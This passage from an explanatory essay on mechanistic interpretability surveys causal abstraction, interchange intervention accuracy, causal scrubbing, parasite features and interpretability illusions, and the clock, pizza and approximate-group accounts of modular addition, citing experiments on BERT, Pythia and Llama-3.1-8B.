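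The network's weights stay fixed throughout. The rotation need not assign every coordinate to the algorithm. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), for example, describes the method with a separate set of coordinates for activity that does not affect behaviour. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extends the method to Boundless DAS, which also learns how many coordinates each result needs, so the researcher does not have to choose the number.

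In all these versions, the researcher has to supply the algorithm. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls the strategy "what-then-where", because researchers first propose what the network computes and then search for where it does so.

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. For a set D of inputs and one source per swap, it is

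(number of pairs (base, source) with matching answers) ÷ |D|².

With k sources per swap, the denominator becomes |D|ᵏ⁺¹. When the base and the source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, so the score over those cases is ordinary accuracy.

The AND network has four inputs and therefore 16 pairs. Swapping h₁ gives the predicted answer for all except the pair discussed above (15 of 16, or about 94%). Swapping y₁ gives the predicted answer for all 16. So an accuracy above 90% can come from testing the wrong variable, especially when most swaps leave the answer unchanged.

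### The network trained on equality

Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers on the equality task, with a random list of numbers for each object. The networks answered perfectly even for objects they had not met in training. The researchers then tested three algorithms, all of which solve the task. One computes both comparisons before the final answer. Another computes only the first comparison and leaves the rest to the final step, while the last merely stores the identity of the first object. For the network with 16 units per layer and the largest number of coordinates tested, the search reached these accuracies:

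| Algorithm's intermediate results | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both comparisons | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| First comparison only | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

Guessing would score about 0.5. The perfect score in the first layer is strong evidence that the network computes both comparisons there, and it has probably combined them by the later layers. The researchers would have missed this without a rotation. Their brute-force search over groups of whole units in the first layer found a best match that scored 0.60, and the match closest to the learned rotation scored 0.73.

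The network's answers could not distinguish the three algorithms, but the swaps are strong evidence against the one that stores the first object. The score of 0.90 for the first comparison alone probably reflects a weakness in the search. Ignoring B₂ turns the three-step algorithm into the one with a single comparison, so a rotation that works perfectly for both comparisons should also work for the first. In a network with 32 units per layer, the search reached 0.99 for each of these two algorithms. All the scores are the best of three attempts, measured on the examples used to learn the rotation.

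A flexible search might find a match in almost anything, so the researchers also ran it on untrained networks with random weights, which do no better than chance on the task. The match accuracy stayed at chance when the hidden layers were small, but rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. High accuracy is therefore weaker evidence that a network implements the algorithm when its hidden layer is very large.

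The researchers also checked whether the coordinates for "the first pair is the same" held that result or held the two objects themselves, which a later layer would then compare. They looked for a second rotation that would separate out the first object's identity, but their best attempts stayed at about 0.5. They concluded that the network stores the relation rather than the objects.

The same check gave a different result for BERT, an early language model, after training on pairs of sentences that differ in one word. The task was to determine whether the first sentence makes the second true. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" makes the same sentence with "car" true, because every taxi is a car. A "not" in the sentences reverses the direction. The proposed algorithm determines whether one word implies the other, checks for negation, and reverses the first result if it finds any. It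 reached an accuracy of 1.00 in the ninth of BERT's twelve layers. But a second rotation split the supposed result of comparing the words into the identities of the two words, with an accuracy of up to 0.98. At that point, BERT seems to have stored both words but not yet compared them.

### Which re-descriptions to allow

Geiger, Harding and Icard define implementation relative to a class 𝒞 of permitted alignment maps. A system L implements an algorithm H if H is a constructive abstraction of L as re-described by some map in 𝒞. They call this relation abstraction under translation.

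The definition relates two causal models, so anyone who applies it to a physical object must first describe that object as a causal model. This is easy for a neural network, whose program already specifies the variables and mechanisms, but much harder for a brain.

Whether a system implements an algorithm can depend on the choice of 𝒞. Geiger, Harding and Icard give the example of a circuit with two intermediate parts, D₁ and D₂. D₁ compares the first pair, as B₁ does. D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four objects, and the output copies it. No part compares the second pair by itself, but the second pair matches exactly when D₁ and D₂ are equal. D₁ and D₂ therefore determine B₁ and B₂, and vice versa, which gives a reversible map from the circuit to the three-step algorithm.

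Under that map, setting B₁ to "same" requires fixing D₁ at 1 and replacing the mechanism of D₂ so that it depends only on whether the second pair matches. The circuit then answers as the algorithm predicts. If 𝒞 contains every reversible function, the circuit implements the three-step algorithm. Many people would say that it uses a different method, and Geiger, Harding and Icard acknowledge this intuition. They accept the broad definition but say that some true claims of implementation explain little.

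Most researchers allow only linear maps, in which each new variable is a weighted sum of activations. Rotations are linear maps, and one rotation was enough for the trained equality network. One argument for the restriction is that later layers can easily use a weighted sum, because their own units compute weighted sums. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no case in which a large pretrained language model stored an algorithm's variable non-linearly. But they cite small networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that store a symbol's position in the size of a pattern of activations and the symbol's identity in the pattern's direction.

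A different problem arises when a network makes mistakes. Suppose it treats one pair of different objects as the same and gives the wrong answer. Strictly, it does not implement the three-step algorithm. It might implement an algorithm with that exception built in, just as the network that drops carries computes exactly the function it outputs. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that the simpler algorithm may still explain more, for example if a larger system corrects the wrong answer, or if the simpler algorithm predicts new cases better.

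Approximate abstraction allows for imperfect matches by measuring how closely the network matches the algorithm. Researchers have to choose how to compare the values in the two, how likely each intervention is, and whether to report an average or the worst case. Interchange intervention accuracy is one such measure. A mistake on one pair of objects hardly lowers it if the chosen inputs seldom include that pair.

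### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes another test, which intervenes only on the network and never on the algorithm. The test starts with a hypothesis that pairs parts of the network with steps of an algorithm. A program then makes only changes that should not matter if the hypothesis is true. If a part corresponds to a step, the program may replace the part's activation with one from any input on which the step has the same value. If the hypothesis gives a part no role, the program may take the replacement from any input.

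For example, the hand-built equality network has h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0 on the input 1, 0, 1, 0. The algorithm records only that the first pair differs, so the program may substitute h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 1 from an input that begins 0, 1, and the answer stays the same. The program works backwards from the output and makes as many random replacements as the hypothesis permits. It then measures how much of the network's performance remains, on a scale where 100% is normal performance and 0% is performance with the right answers shuffled.

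Redwood Research applied the method to a small network that judges whether every opening bracket in a sequence has a matching closing one. The network kept 88% of its performance under the replacements permitted by a hypothesis about which parts check the number of brackets and which check their nesting. Adding claims about how the network checks the nesting reduced this to 72%. More specific claims permit more replacements, so they are harder to satisfy. The researchers also studied how a two-layer language model continues repeated text, predicting B after A if "AB" has appeared earlier. The model kept only 35% of its performance under a simple hypothesis, but 86% after they added more routes for information to the hypothesis.

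Causal scrubbing accepts some hypotheses that interchange interventions reject. In a 2023 comparison of the methods, Erik Jenner and colleagues give the example of a hypothesis with one step for every part of the network, where each step only stores everything it receives. Under this hypothesis, all the information in every part matters, so causal scrubbing makes no replacements and performance cannot fall. Interchange interventions reject the hypothesis because they require the algorithm to produce the network's answer after each swap, and an algorithm that only stores its inputs never answers "yes" or "no".

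In another respect, causal scrubbing is stricter. Suppose part B affects the output both directly and through part C. Causal scrubbing makes a copy of B for each route and can run the copies on different inputs. If C also receives signals computed from a third input, the output may depend on all three at once. Ordinary swaps of B and C can mix only two inputs, so they may miss a failure that appears only when all three are mixed.

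Jenner and colleagues also show why a test should change several steps together. A network might have five identical parts that each check whether a number lies between 5 and 10, with the final output decided by majority vote. A false hypothesis could hold that two parts check only for "at least 5", two check only for "at most 10" and one checks for both, and that the network outputs "yes" if at least four parts do. Replacing one part's output with its output from a run on another number never exposes the error, but replacing two can. If the network runs on 7 and the two supposed "at least 5" parts are given their outputs from a run on 3, the hypothesis predicts "no" because only three parts still output "yes". The network actually outputs "yes" because three is a majority.

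Neither method can test steps that a hypothesis does not mention. A comment on *practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* gives the example of sorting a list by quicksort or mergesort. The two algorithms are indistinguishable if the hypothesis treats the whole sort as one step, but causal scrubbing should reject a hypothesis that divides quicksort into several steps if the network uses mergesort.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues argue that causal scrubbing establishes less than interchange interventions do. Causal scrubbing uses the algorithm only to choose replacements, so it does not show that changing a step of the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network.

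Even so, few hypotheses have passed the test. Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's creators, later said its main contribution was negative results, which led the team to give up this line of research within months. He believed nobody had yet produced a very faithful explanation of any network beyond toy size. Another researcher replied that hypotheses about small networks trained on modular arithmetic had held up quite well under the test.

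## Why the wrong algorithm can pass a causal test

Interchange interventions can be much easier to pass than causal scrubbing, because the researcher chooses the alignment map, and a flexible enough map can produce the predicted answers itself. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if any reversible map is allowed, then under fairly weak assumptions a network that performs a task implements every algorithm for that task. Chalmers answered Putnam by requiring a mapping to hold in cases that never arise. The theorem shows that testing such cases is not enough if the mapping is unrestricted.

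### Five assumptions and a proof

The theorem assumes the following about the network and the algorithm:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could put them in a numbered list, even if the list never ended. Texts and digital images satisfy this.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has some setting of the activations that makes the network give it, without a tie.
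4. The network has enough units, in the right order, to give each of the algorithm's variables a unit of its own and leave at least one unit in each layer unused.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

If these assumptions hold, some alignment map gives the algorithm perfect interchange intervention accuracy. Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, almost always satisfy the second assumption when their weights are random, if rounding is ignored. The third can fail because some language models have tokens they can never output, but this seems to be rare in practice.

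The proof builds the map one layer at a time. For example, the equality task with objects 0 and 1 has 16 possible inputs, which we can number from 1 to 16. Suppose a network does the task correctly and has a layer of two units. The map re-describes the activations that input k produces in that layer as the code (k, k). Each coordinate now identifies the input on its own, so the experimenter can determine an intermediate result, such as whether the first pair matches, by looking up the input in the first coordinate. To copy that result from input 5 into a run on input 12, the experimenter replaces the first coordinate, which gives the code (5, 12).

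No input produces this code, so the map's designer can choose which activations it stands for. The designer works out what the algorithm would answer if it took the first comparison from input 5 and everything else from input 12. If the answer is "yes", the designer picks some unused activations that make the network answer "yes". The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist, and since small changes to them don't change the answer, there are infinitely many. Doing this for all 240 mixed codes gives a perfect score. The same method works for an algorithm that stores only the first object, or for any other algorithm that solves the task.

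The map does the computing here, which is the same complaint Manheim made about mappings from rocks. The network's own processing matters only when the base and source are the same input, because the swap then changes nothing. These cases make up 16 of the 256 pairs in the example, so a network that got every input wrong could still score 240 out of 256, or about 94%.

### Matches in untrained networks

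Proving that a map exists does not show that anyone could find it, so Sutter, Minder and colleagues tried to learn such maps using a second neural network in which every step is reversible. They compared these non-linear maps with linear ones and with swaps of whole units.

They first repeated the equality experiment by Geiger, Wu and colleagues, in which linear maps had found the two comparisons in the first layer but not in the third. The non-linear maps reached nearly perfect accuracy in all three layers, so the earlier conclusion about where the network makes the comparisons depends on allowing only linear maps. The researchers then tried untrained networks with random weights. The most complex map still reached more than 80% accuracy in the first layer, where guessing would give about 50%.

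The algorithm that stores the first object was an exception, staying near 50% with every kind of map, even though the theorem implies that a perfect map exists if its assumptions hold. The network still had the information, since no two of 1.28 million inputs gave the same activations. When the researchers trained the map on only 1,000 examples, it matched the algorithm on over 99% of them. With 1.28 million examples, it did not get above 55% even on its training examples. The learned map was probably too small to memorise as much as the proof requires.

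The second task used ordinary sentences. A text introduces Juana and Kristi and then continues "Kristi gave it to", which a language model should complete with "Juana". The proposed algorithm computes one intermediate result, whether the giver is the person named first, and then outputs the other person's name. The researchers tested it on four models from the Pythia family, with between 31 million and 410 million weights. Only the two largest learned to do the task. Yet non-linear maps gave nearly perfect accuracy for all four models before training, when their weights were still random.

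These results fall outside the theorem because an untrained model does not satisfy the fifth assumption. But the example with 16 inputs suggests why they are possible. When an experiment draws its pairs from a large set of sentences, it almost never pairs a sentence with itself, so it rarely tests the answers the model gives without a swap. Researchers can guard against this by reporting accuracy both with and without swaps.

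### A neuron that does nothing

Allowing only linear maps blocks the construction in the proof, because a linear map cannot assign activations to each mixed code separately. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a wrong algorithm can still pass the causal test with only linear maps. The paper begins with a thought experiment about a language model that writes "is" after singular subjects and "are" after plural ones.

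Suppose a coordinate s in one layer controls the verb, so that the model writes "is" when s is negative and "are" when s is positive. We then add a unit g to the same layer, with an activation of −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones. The unit has no outgoing connections, so adding it doesn't change the model's behavior on any input.

A researcher then proposes an absurd algorithm in which the subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural. For "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter", let s be −0.5, since both subjects are singular. The researcher rotates the plane of g and s by 45° and treats (g + s)/√2 as the gender feature. Copying this coordinate from the woman's sentence into the man's has the following effect:

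| Run | g | s | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | −1 | −0.5 | is |
| Woman | 1 | −0.5 | is |
| Man, with the rotated coordinate from the woman | 0 | 0.5 | are |

The swap changes the verb as the absurd algorithm predicts, although g affects nothing in the model. The two runs differ only in g, but the rotation adds half of that difference to s. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. It combines two directions that the model itself does not connect: a discriminative direction, which separates the inputs into two classes, and a steering direction, which changes the output.

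They also prove that linear maps can create parasite features under fairly general conditions. Write r for the direction along which a map reads the supposed feature and w for the direction along which it writes it. After a swap, the activations are

h_new = h_base + (r · (h_source − h_base)) w.

A rotation has to read and write along the same direction, but a general linear map can use two different ones and can also amplify the difference. In the simplest case, the discriminative and steering directions are at right angles. Let the two classes lie more than δ from zero on opposite sides of the discriminative direction, and let e be the largest difference along it between two inputs of the same class. Along the steering direction, let the output be settled beyond −t and t, let m be the furthest that any activation lies from zero, and let c be the closest that any comes to a threshold. A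 map that amplifies the difference by λ then works if

(m + t) / 2δ < λ < c / e.

The lower limit ensures that a swap between classes moves the activations across both thresholds, and the upper limit ensures that a swap within a class does not. If δ is 1, e is 0.2, m is 3, and t and c are both 1, any λ between 2 and 5 works. A rotation cannot amplify, so it needs a much wider separation between the classes (δ greater than m + t) and a limit on the variation within each class.

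The proof shows only that swaps within a class leave the output unchanged, so the match is complete only if the network's ordinary answers agree with the algorithm's. They disagree in the gender example, where the model writes "is" after "The woman next to the counter" without intervention, so an ordinary test exposes the false algorithm. A parasite feature is harder to detect when the false algorithm gives the right answers.

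### The carry in Llama-3.1-8B

In one such case, a benchmark for interpretability methods proposes that language models add two-digit numbers by summing the ones, summing the tens and recording whether there is a carry. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 has a carry, and 18 + 11 = 29 does not. If the proposal is right, replacing the model's record of the carry in the first sum with its record from the second should change the answer from 91 to 81.

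Sutter, Yao and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta that gets about 99% of such sums right. Earlier researchers had failed to find the carry with rotations. Sutter, Yao and colleagues added a linear change to two of the rotated coordinates and could then control the tens digit by swapping one coordinate, which counts as finding the carry by the usual standard.

They then checked how the model used the two coordinates. One direction separated sums with a carry from sums without one, but moving along it did not change the answer by 10. Moving along a second direction, at right angles to the first, did. When they applied the same method to ordinary subject-verb agreement, which the model they tested does perform, the direction that separated the cases aligned with the direction that changed the output.

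Next, they removed both coordinates from the model's activations. Accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random coordinates left it at 99.12% on average, with a variation of 0.13 points, so the supposed feature mattered slightly more than random coordinates. But 45 of the 100 possible pairs of final digits require a carry, so the model should have made far more mistakes if it stored the carry only in those two coordinates.

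The most convincing evidence comes from searches for a map under which the carry changes the answer by 1, by 2, and so on up to 9, instead of by 10. Every search succeeded, with an accuracy of at least 96.6%. Carrying a one does not change a sum by 3, so the success of the search for 10 is weak evidence that the model carries in the proposed way. The model may still represent the carry elsewhere or non-linearly.

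### Interpretability illusions

The parasite-features paper continues an argument between Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues, who wrote *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2024), and Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, who published a reply. Atticus Geiger, one of the main developers of causal abstraction, co-wrote both Makelov's paper and the reply.

According to Sutter, Yao and colleagues, Makelov's team warned that a swap can combine two directions that are useless separately. One separates the inputs but lies in the network's null space, so moving along it doesn't affect the output. The other is dormant, meaning that it has the same value for all the inputs but would change the output if the activations moved along it. A swap along a direction between the two changes the output by activating a pathway that the network does not normally use. Makelov's team called this an interpretability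 illusion because the researcher seems to have found where the network stores a feature.

Wu's team replied that a swap can use the null space without being misleading. For example, suppose the first object in each pair given to the hand-built equality network is never smaller than the second. Then the unit h₂ is always 0, and h₁ alone records whether the first pair differs. Later layers use only the sum h₁ + h₂, so raising h₁ and lowering h₂ by the same amount has no effect. Copying h₁ moves the activations partly along this ineffective direction, but the swap is not misleading, because h₁ is where the network stores the comparison.

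This reply succeeds against any rule that rejects every swap involving the null space, but it does not show that activating a dormant pathway through a swap reveals how the network normally works. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* traces the disagreement to what each side wants from an explanation. Wu's team argued that features found this way still let people predict and control a network, and they considered that enough.

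Sutter, Yao and colleagues regard interpretability illusions as a special case of parasite features. In their account, the network may use a parasite feature's discriminative direction elsewhere, and the steering direction need not be dormant. The feature is false because the network does not connect the two directions. They admit that it is hard to define when two directions are unconnected, but offer two conditions, either of which is usually sufficient: the directions concern unrelated properties, such as gender and number, or moving along one does not affect what the other does. To apply the first condition, a researcher already needs some idea of how a competent network would do the task.

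### One small network, 159 placements

Complicated maps are not the only source of false or competing matches. The researchers behind *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* studied a network small enough for an exhaustive search, with two hidden layers of three units each. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They tested two algorithms with different intermediate steps. The first computes OR and NAND (which is 0 only when both inputs are 1) and then checks that both results are 1. The second looks separately for "A but not B" and "B but not A", and then checks whether it found either:

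| A | B | OR | NAND | A but not B | B but not A | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first algorithm treats the two middle rows alike until the end, while the second distinguishes them, yet both achieved perfect interchange intervention accuracy. Together, they fitted the network's units in 159 different ways. These results cover only two of the 56 algorithms for XOR that, by the researchers' count, a network of this depth could compute.

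They also tried the opposite strategy of first finding a part of the network that does the task by itself and then interpreting its units. They found 85 such parts, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. Choosing the part with the fewest connections did not single out one explanation.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, but the reduction stopped at about four functions.

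Some of these explanations may be compatible, because a network can store the same result in two places, and both placements would then be correct. XOR also has only four inputs (apart from the small random noise the researchers added), which leaves few swaps that could expose a wrong algorithm. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how many explanations would fit a language model tested on thousands of varied sentences. But it does show that more than one algorithm can reach perfect accuracy, even when researchers match an algorithm's steps to whole units without rotating anything.

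### Allowing only simple maps

Most researchers already allow only linear maps, and one of the Pythia experiments seems to support this restriction. The largest model began to do the task with the two names after about 3,000 training steps. The most complex map fitted the algorithm almost perfectly throughout training, whereas the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly as the model's performance did. Sutter, Minder and colleagues are inclined to take this as support for linear maps, but say they cannot justify this formally.

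Networks may store some information non-linearly. There is evidence that language models represent the days of the week as points around a circle, for example. If researchers allow only linear maps, they may miss the algorithm such a network really uses. They may also still accept a false one, as the gender neuron example shows for rotations and the carry example shows for maps that are only slightly more flexible.

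Researchers faced a similar choice with probes, which are classifiers trained to read a piece of information from a network's activations. A complex enough probe can compute that information itself. Researchers proposed controlling for how much a probe can memorise and measuring how much accuracy each increase in complexity adds. According to Sutter, Minder and colleagues, the debate never produced an agreed solution.

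The experiment on changing sums by 1 to 9 suggests that researchers can test a class of maps before trusting it by using it to search for features that nobody believes the network has. If they find one, the class is too flexible for that task. Other features they find with the class could still be parasites even if this search fails, because the geometry a parasite needs might exist in one case and not another.

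### Testing on new cases

A map that only memorises mixed codes should fail on inputs that were not in its training data. In their main experiment on names, Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested the maps on new sentences, but some of the names had appeared in training. When they used only names that had not appeared in training, they could not find a map that worked for the untrained model. For the trained model, non-linear maps still worked perfectly and linear maps worked fairly well. This is good evidence that the first result depended partly on memorised names, and that the trained model contributes something the untrained one does not.

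Testing on new cases does not expose every false match. In the equality experiment, each object was a random list of four numbers, so the test objects were almost certainly new. The map for the untrained network still scored over 80% on them. A complex map can presumably learn to compare the objects itself, so it would work on new objects for the same reason a trained network does.

Parasite features also carry over to new cases. In another experiment, Sutter, Yao and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences that praised or criticised something, then asked for the overall sentiment. They trained a map to make the topic control the answer, with entertainment leading to "positive" and food to "negative". They trained it on sentences with words such as "movie" and "meal", and tested it on sentences with other words, such as "concert" and "breakfast". Swapping the supposed feature between topics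 still made the intended answer 37 times more likely relative to the other one, on average. The model does distinguish food from entertainment, and it does have a direction that changes the sentiment it reports. Both facts hold for new words, so a map that joins the two directions will work for them too.

### Asking whether the feature is needed

Researchers can also remove a supposed feature and see whether the network still does the task. Removing the supposed carry from Llama-3.1-8B reduced accuracy only slightly, which suggests that the model doesn't rely on it. But this test can mislead in both directions. For example, language models sometimes compensate for a removed part, so a feature that the model normally uses may seem unnecessary. Sutter, Yao and colleagues therefore treat the small fall in accuracy as strong evidence rather than proof.

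A false feature can also seem necessary. In the model with the inert gender unit, setting the rotated coordinate (g + s)/√2 to zero changes s to (s − g)/2. For the man's sentence, s goes from −0.5 to 0.25, and the model wrongly outputs "are". Removing the supposed gender feature causes this error only because the coordinate overlaps with s, which the model uses to choose the verb.

Removing only the inert unit would have no effect, which would expose the mistake. To do this, a researcher has to work out which direction distinguishes the inputs and which one changes the output, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues did when they mapped the plane containing the carry. Separating them is easy in a plane with two known directions, but much harder when a map mixes hundreds of coordinates.

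### Separating implementation from explanation

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that a system can easily count as implementing an algorithm, but they set a higher standard for explanations, much as Schweizer did in reply to Putnam. They hold that the value of a computational explanation depends on how well it generalises and predicts. Someone who takes this view can agree that an untrained Pythia model implements the algorithm for names under some map, and add that this doesn't help us predict which name the model will write.

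The reply works only if we say what an explanation should predict. Geiger, Harding and Icard hold that a good causal explanation lets us answer questions about what would happen if things were different, and gives us some control over the system. A parasite feature meets part of this standard, because anyone who knows the map can predict what swaps will do and use them to change the verb. But it is a poor guide to other questions, such as what the model would write if it read about a woman instead of a man, or whether it could still add without the supposed carry. The feature may satisfy an engineer who only wants to control the output, but it should not satisfy someone who wants to know how the model will behave when no one intervenes on it.

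Geiger, Harding and Icard note that many philosophers take an internal state's content to depend on its causes and effects within an algorithm. On that view, if a network implements too many algorithms, its states may also represent too many things. Even an untrained model's activations might count as representing who gave the mango to whom. To avoid this, a theory of representation has to rely on a narrower relation than implementation under an arbitrary map.

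Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) defend a more demanding aim in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They argue that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand, so how faithful an explanation is to a network is a well-defined question that its usefulness to a particular researcher would not settle. Their view fits the case of the inert gender unit, where we know every connection and can say that the proposed explanation is false. It does not imply that only one explanation of a network can be faithful, or that interchange intervention accuracy measures faithfulness, since the false explanation passes that test.

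## Algorithms found in networks that do arithmetic

Researchers have tested claims about which algorithm a network implements most thoroughly on small networks that do arithmetic. Arithmetic tasks often have few enough inputs to check every one, and mathematicians already know several ways to do them. Even so, different teams have attributed different algorithms to the same kind of network.

Some of these disputes are about what happens inside the network, while others are about how much detail a description should include. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the second kind with the programs that train networks. One person can correctly say that a program uses stochastic gradient descent, while another correctly says that it uses Adam, a more specific version of that method.

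### Adding on a circle

Modular addition keeps only the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number, the modulus. Clocks use a modulus of 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add with a modulus of 113. The network gives each of the 113 possible answers a score and outputs the answer with the highest one. According to Nanda and colleagues, it works as follows:

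1. It places each number a on a circle at the angle wa, storing the point as cos(wa) and sin(wa). The step between neighbouring numbers is w = 360° × k/113, for some whole number k.
2. It combines the points for a and b into the point for their sum:
   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the right answer.
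4. It does this for several values of k and adds up the scores.

For 10 + 3 on an ordinary clock with k = 1, w is 30°. The number 10 is at 300°, with coordinates 0.5 and −0.87, and 3 is at 90°, with coordinates 0 and 1. Step 2 gives 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87 and −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. These are the coordinates of the point at 30°, which stands for 1.

The correct answer, 1, gets a score of 1, but its neighbours 0 and 2 get 0.87, so a little noise could change the output. A second circle with k = 5 puts neighbouring numbers 150° apart. With both circles, the correct answer scores 2 and no wrong answer scores more than 1. The trained network used five circles.

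The first evidence comes from the weights. The network learns to represent each input number as an embedding, a list of 128 activations. As the input changes, these activations vary in waves at only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and later layers use five of those. The weights that produce the scores consist almost entirely of waves at the same five frequencies. They act on ten combinations of hidden activations, and the sines and cosines in step 2 account for 93% to 98% of the variation in these combinations.

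Nanda and colleagues then replaced the activations of 433 of the network's 512 hidden units with values from fitted formulas, which raised the loss by only 3%. Keeping only the five frequencies in the scores lowered the loss by 70%. Removing the ten combinations from the hidden layer raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 the network would get by giving every answer the same probability. By contrast, removing the supposed carry from Llama-3.1-8B hardly affected its sums.

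Before it learned this method, the network soon memorised the answers to its training pairs, which were 30% of all possible pairs. It failed on most other pairs until about 10,000 passes through the training data. The circles formed earlier, between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes. Over that period the loss on the training pairs stayed flat, but removing the five frequencies harmed the network's performance more and more, so it was changing how it produced the same answers.

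The experiments only partly explain step 2. It requires multiplying two numbers, which a single ReLU unit cannot do. Later disputes have mainly been about this step.

### Clocks and pizzas

A transformer's attention layer can multiply: it uses the input to calculate how much information to copy from each position, then multiplies the information by these amounts. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared ordinary transformers with ones whose attention was fixed at a constant value. Both kinds learned to add perfectly modulo 59, and the networks they analysed placed the numbers on circles. They concluded that the ordinary network used the method above, which they called the clock, and that the constant-attention network used a new method, which they called the pizza.

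The pizza method takes the midpoint between the two numbers' points on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, it gives these results:

| Numbers | Sum | Angle of midpoint | Distance from centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 15° | 0.97 |
| 10 and 3 | 1 | 15° | 0.26 |
| 6 and 7 | 1 | 195° | 0.97 |
| 1 and 7 | 8 | none | 0 |
| 2 and 8 | 10 | none | 0 |

The midpoints for all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so the network can find the sum from which line the midpoint is on. This takes absolute values rather than multiplication, and two ReLU units can compute an absolute value, since |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). But the method fails for numbers directly opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is the centre. Using several circles helps, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

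The two methods give different scores:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

In a pizza network, the right answer's score should therefore depend on how far apart the two numbers are. Zhong and colleagues measured this on a scale from 0 to 1, where low values mean strong dependence. The value was 0.17 for the network with constant attention and 0.85 for the ordinary one. When they reduced the constant-attention network to a single circle, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula. Its accuracy fell to 33%, and it got no right answers for some differences between the two numbers, as the pizza account predicts.

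In networks trained with only partly fixed attention, the method changed sharply between clock and pizza as more attention was allowed. Networks can also learn other methods, since only about a third of the one-layer networks that learned the task perfectly had the circular embeddings that clock and pizza both use.

This is a claim about the networks, because the two methods compute different intermediate results. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute this claim in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They downloaded a clock network and a pizza network trained by Zhong's team and looked at the totals that hidden units receive before ReLU. If attention had already computed the sum's position, as in the clock method, these totals would form a ring. In both networks they formed a filled disc, the shape that midpoints form.

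Their explanation is that each hidden unit in the first layer receives roughly one wave from each input, cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ). If the shifts φ and ψ are equal, this can be rewritten as

(cos wa + cos wb)cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb)sin φ.

The unit then depends only on the sum of the two points, which is twice their midpoint. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained hundreds of networks and found that the shifts were usually nearly equal, with or without ordinary attention. They conclude that the clock method is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

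Their evidence about what reaches the hidden layer is better, because they examined it directly in the same trained networks. But the difference that Zhong and colleagues measured in the scores remains. The two kinds of network may begin with the same disc and use it somewhat differently.

### One algorithm for modular addition

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) gives a more abstract description that covers both the clock and the pizza. It starts from the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

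A network that adds modulo a prime such as 59 cannot use the Chinese remainder theorem exactly, because 59 has no smaller factors. McCracken and colleagues argue that it does something similar with approximate groups. Each hidden unit responds when the sum is in a group of numbers that are close together on that unit's circle. Groups from different circles overlap, and the right answer gets the most total support from the units.

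They compare this to breadth-first search, a way of exploring a network of links that programmers can write with different data structures. On this view, the clock and the pizza are two ways of carrying out one algorithm, so people who disagree about whether the networks share an algorithm may only be choosing different levels of description.

Abstract descriptions are easier to satisfy than specific ones, and McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that any unit that computes a wave fits their definition of an approximate group. Their prediction about the number of circles is more informative. They proved that a number of circles proportional to the logarithm of the modulus is enough to separate right answers clearly from wrong ones, and the number in their trained networks followed this pattern closely across a wide range of moduli.

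*Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) offers a reason why circles keep appearing. Changing the order or grouping of numbers doesn't change their sum. The paper argues that if a network has learned both of these facts about modular addition, its embeddings will settle along a closed helix, a loop that can wind around several circles at once. If so, finding circles shows that the network has learned the structure of the task, but is only weak evidence of how it combines the numbers.

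### Multiplying permutations
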